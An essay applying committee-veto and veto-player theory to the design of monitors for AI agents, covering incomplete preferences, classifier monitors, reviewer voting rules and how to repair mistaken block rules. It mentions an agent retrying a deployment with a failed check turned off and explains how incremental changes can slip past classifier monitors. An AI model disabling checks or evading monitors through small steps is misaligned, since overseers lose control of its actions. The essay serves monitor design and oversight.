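The group starts at A. The second and third teams vote to move to C, then the first and second vote to move to B, and finally the first and third vote to move to A−. Each step has a majority, but all three teams prefer A to A−. If each team had a veto, the group would have stayed at A.

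In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth also argues the converse, that for any preferences over a finite number of options that contain no cycle, some committee whose members all have vetoes will behave in exactly the same way. A cycle would be preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The logging example needs two members, because a single ranking would have to place B above or below A. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where traders refuse any deal that leaves them worse off. The traders never agree as a group to redistribute wealth among themselves, so the market's later behaviour depends on who became rich earlier.

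### Trading vetoes

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such groups are stable. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that the members can gain by giving up some of their vetoes.

Suppose one server uses A− and can switch only to B, while another uses B and can switch only to A. The security team vetoes the first switch and the privacy team vetoes the second. If the teams agree to drop both vetoes, the company ends up with one server on B and one on A, instead of one on A− and one on B. Both teams prefer this result, provided the two servers matter equally.

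Wentworth and Lorell apply the argument to groups that don't yet know which choices will come up. If one kind of switch is likely to come up more often than the other, a team can agree to waive its veto at random, only some of the time, so that B stays as common as before and A replaces some of A−. They conclude that groups will tend to make such deals until they act on a single complete ranking.

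The deals require teams to make binding promises and have similar expectations about future choices. Teams in one company can often do both, but a deal that suits them may not suit others, such as the customers whose records are in the logs, who have no vote. The privacy team's waiver also prevents it from blocking a switch from B to A that turns out to be a mistake, so whoever is responsible for the whole system should know about the deal.

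### Do sensible agents need complete preferences?

The argument about vetoes is part of a larger dispute over "coherence arguments". According to these arguments, an agent will follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility, the average of a numerical score over possible outcomes. A dominated strategy is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about, and better in none. Since a score ranks every pair of options, an agent that acts this way has no gaps in its preferences.

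Thornley objects that none of the theorems people cite for this claim prove it. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. It does not establish what happens to agents that violate them. Rohin Shah replied that it is easy to prove a theorem about agents that nobody can lead in circles. He agreed that no theorem met Thornley's definition, but found the definition odd.

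Another argument for completeness is that an agent with preference gaps between A and B and between B and A− might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it had. Thornley answers that the agent need not do this, because it can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. A committee with vetoes avoids the loss because one member refuses the first swap.

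The committee does worse when the company can get from A− to A only by way of B, because the security team blocks the first step and the company stays at A−. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley proposes that the group compare whole sequences of moves and reject a sequence if another available one is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. Under this rule, the group would go from A− through B to A without settling which of A and B it prefers in general.

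Wentworth answered that agents rarely know in advance which moves they will be offered. Thornley thinks a group unaware of a missed gain has no reason to change its preferences because of it. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley with formal proofs that an agent using a similar rule avoids dominated plans, even when outcomes are uncertain, and that some gaps in its preferences remain however many choices it faces.

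Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps in its preferences may have no reason to keep them. This matters for his proposal in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) to train AI agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, in the hope that they would not resist being shut down.

A group can keep its vetoes and still act sensibly, but its monitors have to consider later steps. Monitors that review an agent's whole plan can accept a temporary step that they would block if they reviewed that step by itself.

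### Monitors that only classify

The committee model suits teams of people better than it suits most monitors. A classifier checks whether an action resembles the harmful actions in its training data or instructions, rather than ranking the proposed state against the present one. This difference undermines the model in several ways.

A classifier may block an improvement that every team wants. For example, it may block the encryption of old logs, because encrypting them means overwriting them, which can look like destroying evidence. The company would then stay at A−, although nobody prefers it.

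The guarantee about small steps also fails. Suppose an agent saves storage by shortening the period the logs cover by five days each month. Each change may look harmless to a classifier, but after a year and a half no logs are left. A person who ranked the results would object well before then. A developer can restore some of the protection by having a monitor compare each proposed setting with a fixed baseline instead of last month's value.

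Classifiers can't bargain either, so any trading of vetoes happens between their owners, who can adjust thresholds or grant exceptions. A language model used as a monitor may also give different verdicts on the same action, as in Fokou's tests, so its flags may not fit any stable ranking.

### More vetoes, fewer possible changes

Political scientists have studied veto groups whose members do have goals. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, defines a veto player as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. If Wᵢ is the set of changes that player i prefers to the present state, the possible changes are those that lie in every player's set:

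W = W₁ ∩ W₂ ∩ … ∩ Wₙ.

Adding a player either shrinks this set or leaves it the same. The set stays the same if the new player's position lies between the existing players' positions. In France, for example, the president's power to refuse government decrees makes little difference when the president belongs to the parliamentary majority. Likewise, a monitor that flags only what others already flag blocks nothing new.

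The result concerns how much can change, and we can infer little from it about whether a change would be good. According to Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, having many veto players tends to keep budget deficits high in countries used to high deficits and low in countries used to low ones. An ensemble of monitors would similarly preserve bad settings as well as good ones.

Tsebelis also stresses the power of whoever makes the proposals, since that player can pick its favorite among the options the others will accept. In an agent system, the agent usually has this role. It chooses among the actions the monitors allow, and adding monitors leaves it fewer to choose from.

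The European Union is an example of a group that reduced its vetoes. For years, its Council of Ministers in practice required unanimity, which gave every government a veto. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, introduced qualified majority voting on many subjects. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and that the single market was complete within five years. The governments had also committed themselves to that goal, so the new voting rule was not the only cause.

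In the parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, the *liberum veto* let one deputy end a session and void everything it had passed. A deputy first did this in 1652, and during the reign of Augustus III (1733–1763), only one session passed any laws. Neighbouring powers bribed deputies to use the veto, and in 1768 Russia used a treaty to guarantee that the veto would survive.

Poland's parliament abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791. It could do so because it was sitting as a confederation, a special session that decided by majority. By then the neighbouring powers had already taken part of the country, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. The veto was only one cause of these losses. It was also far more drastic than a monitor's block, which stops one action and leaves the agent's other work in place.

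### One mistaken objection

Foreign money made the Polish veto worse, but a group can block too much even when all its members mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, start from the opposite problem, in which a group acts too readily. If any of several people can take an action alone, the one who most overestimates its value decides whether it happens. Adding people makes it more likely that one of them will take a harmful action by mistake.

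In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus an independent, bell-shaped error. The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any one person can spoil an action. Suppose five reviewers consider a change to a monitor, and their errors have a standard deviation of 1. A good change has a value of 1 and a bad one a value of −1. Each reviewer misjudges either kind 16% of the time:

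| Approvals needed | Good changes blocked | Bad changes adopted |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 0.01% | 58% |
| Three of five | 3% | 3% |
| All five | 58% | 0.01% |

The any-can-block rule requires all five approvals. It is better than a majority rule only if the total harm at stake in bad proposals is more than about 18 times the benefit at stake in good ones. That could well be true of proposals to remove a company's main safeguard, but probably not of proposals to correct a spelling mistake in a rule.

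Reviewers can reduce the problem without changing the voting rule. An objection changes the outcome only if everyone else approves, and their approval is evidence that the objector is wrong. In one version of the model, one of two reviewers should object only when the estimated value is below −0.54, and one of four only when it is below −1. People are unlikely to calculate these thresholds, but they can ask why nobody else objected.

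Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that lone dissenters have sometimes done a great deal of good, and that a group's bias can be useful if it offsets another bias. For example, if managers keep pressing for looser monitors because blocks slow down their projects, a rule that favours objectors may bring the result closer to what careful reviewers would have chosen.

### When the repair is the blocked action

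Auto mode's default rules, as Anthropic described them in March 2026, block an agent from disabling logging or editing its own permission settings. If an agent could freely edit its permissions, none of its other restrictions would be secure. In one example based on Anthropic's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent tried again with the check turned off.

But repairing a monitor can look like tampering with it. Suppose an administrator wants to stop the agent from deleting logs, but mistypes the rule so that it also blocks reading them. When she asks the agent to correct the rule, the classifier blocks the edit because it loosens the agent's own permissions. In auto mode she should be able to approve the edit by naming it specifically, or change the file by hand. If blocks were final and the agent were the only way to edit the file, the mistake would be permanent.

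Each added monitor can make such repairs harder. A monitor that flags every attempt to change a monitor also protects itself from removal, even if it has no wish to survive.

The most direct remedy is to let people change monitors through a separate channel, without going through the agent. The agent can still draft a long list of corrections for a person to check and apply. The Polish reformers needed a similar channel, a session in which the ordinary veto could not be used. Anyone with access to a channel for changing monitors could remove every safeguard at once, so it needs its own log and approvals.

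Those approvals can follow a different voting rule from the one for the agent's actions. A company might keep any-can-block for actions but let three of five reviewers approve a change to a monitor. The rule for approving changes also has to cover changes to itself. Amending the United Nations Charter, for instance, requires ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each can veto the removal of its own veto.

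An expiry date changes what happens if nobody agrees. Tsebelis notes that veto players protect the default outcome, which is usually but not always the status quo. If a block rule lapses after six months, anyone who can veto its renewal can end it, and so can a team that forgets the date. Expiry is therefore risky for a main safeguard and better suited to exceptions. If an engineer has to turn off logging for an hour to fix a full disk, the permission should end by itself, so that logging resumes unless someone decides otherwise.

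Naming an owner for each monitor avoids the deadlock. Bostrom and colleagues show that letting one arbitrary member decide, such as the tallest, removes the group's bias towards acting or blocking, but it doesn't protect against that member's errors. With the error rates above, a single owner would reject 16% of good changes and adopt 16% of bad ones, compared with 3% of each for a majority vote of five.

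A company could therefore let each monitor's owner make small, reversible repairs alone but require a majority to remove a monitor or permanently loosen it. Each owner also needs a deputy who can act when the owner is away, or an urgent repair may have to wait.
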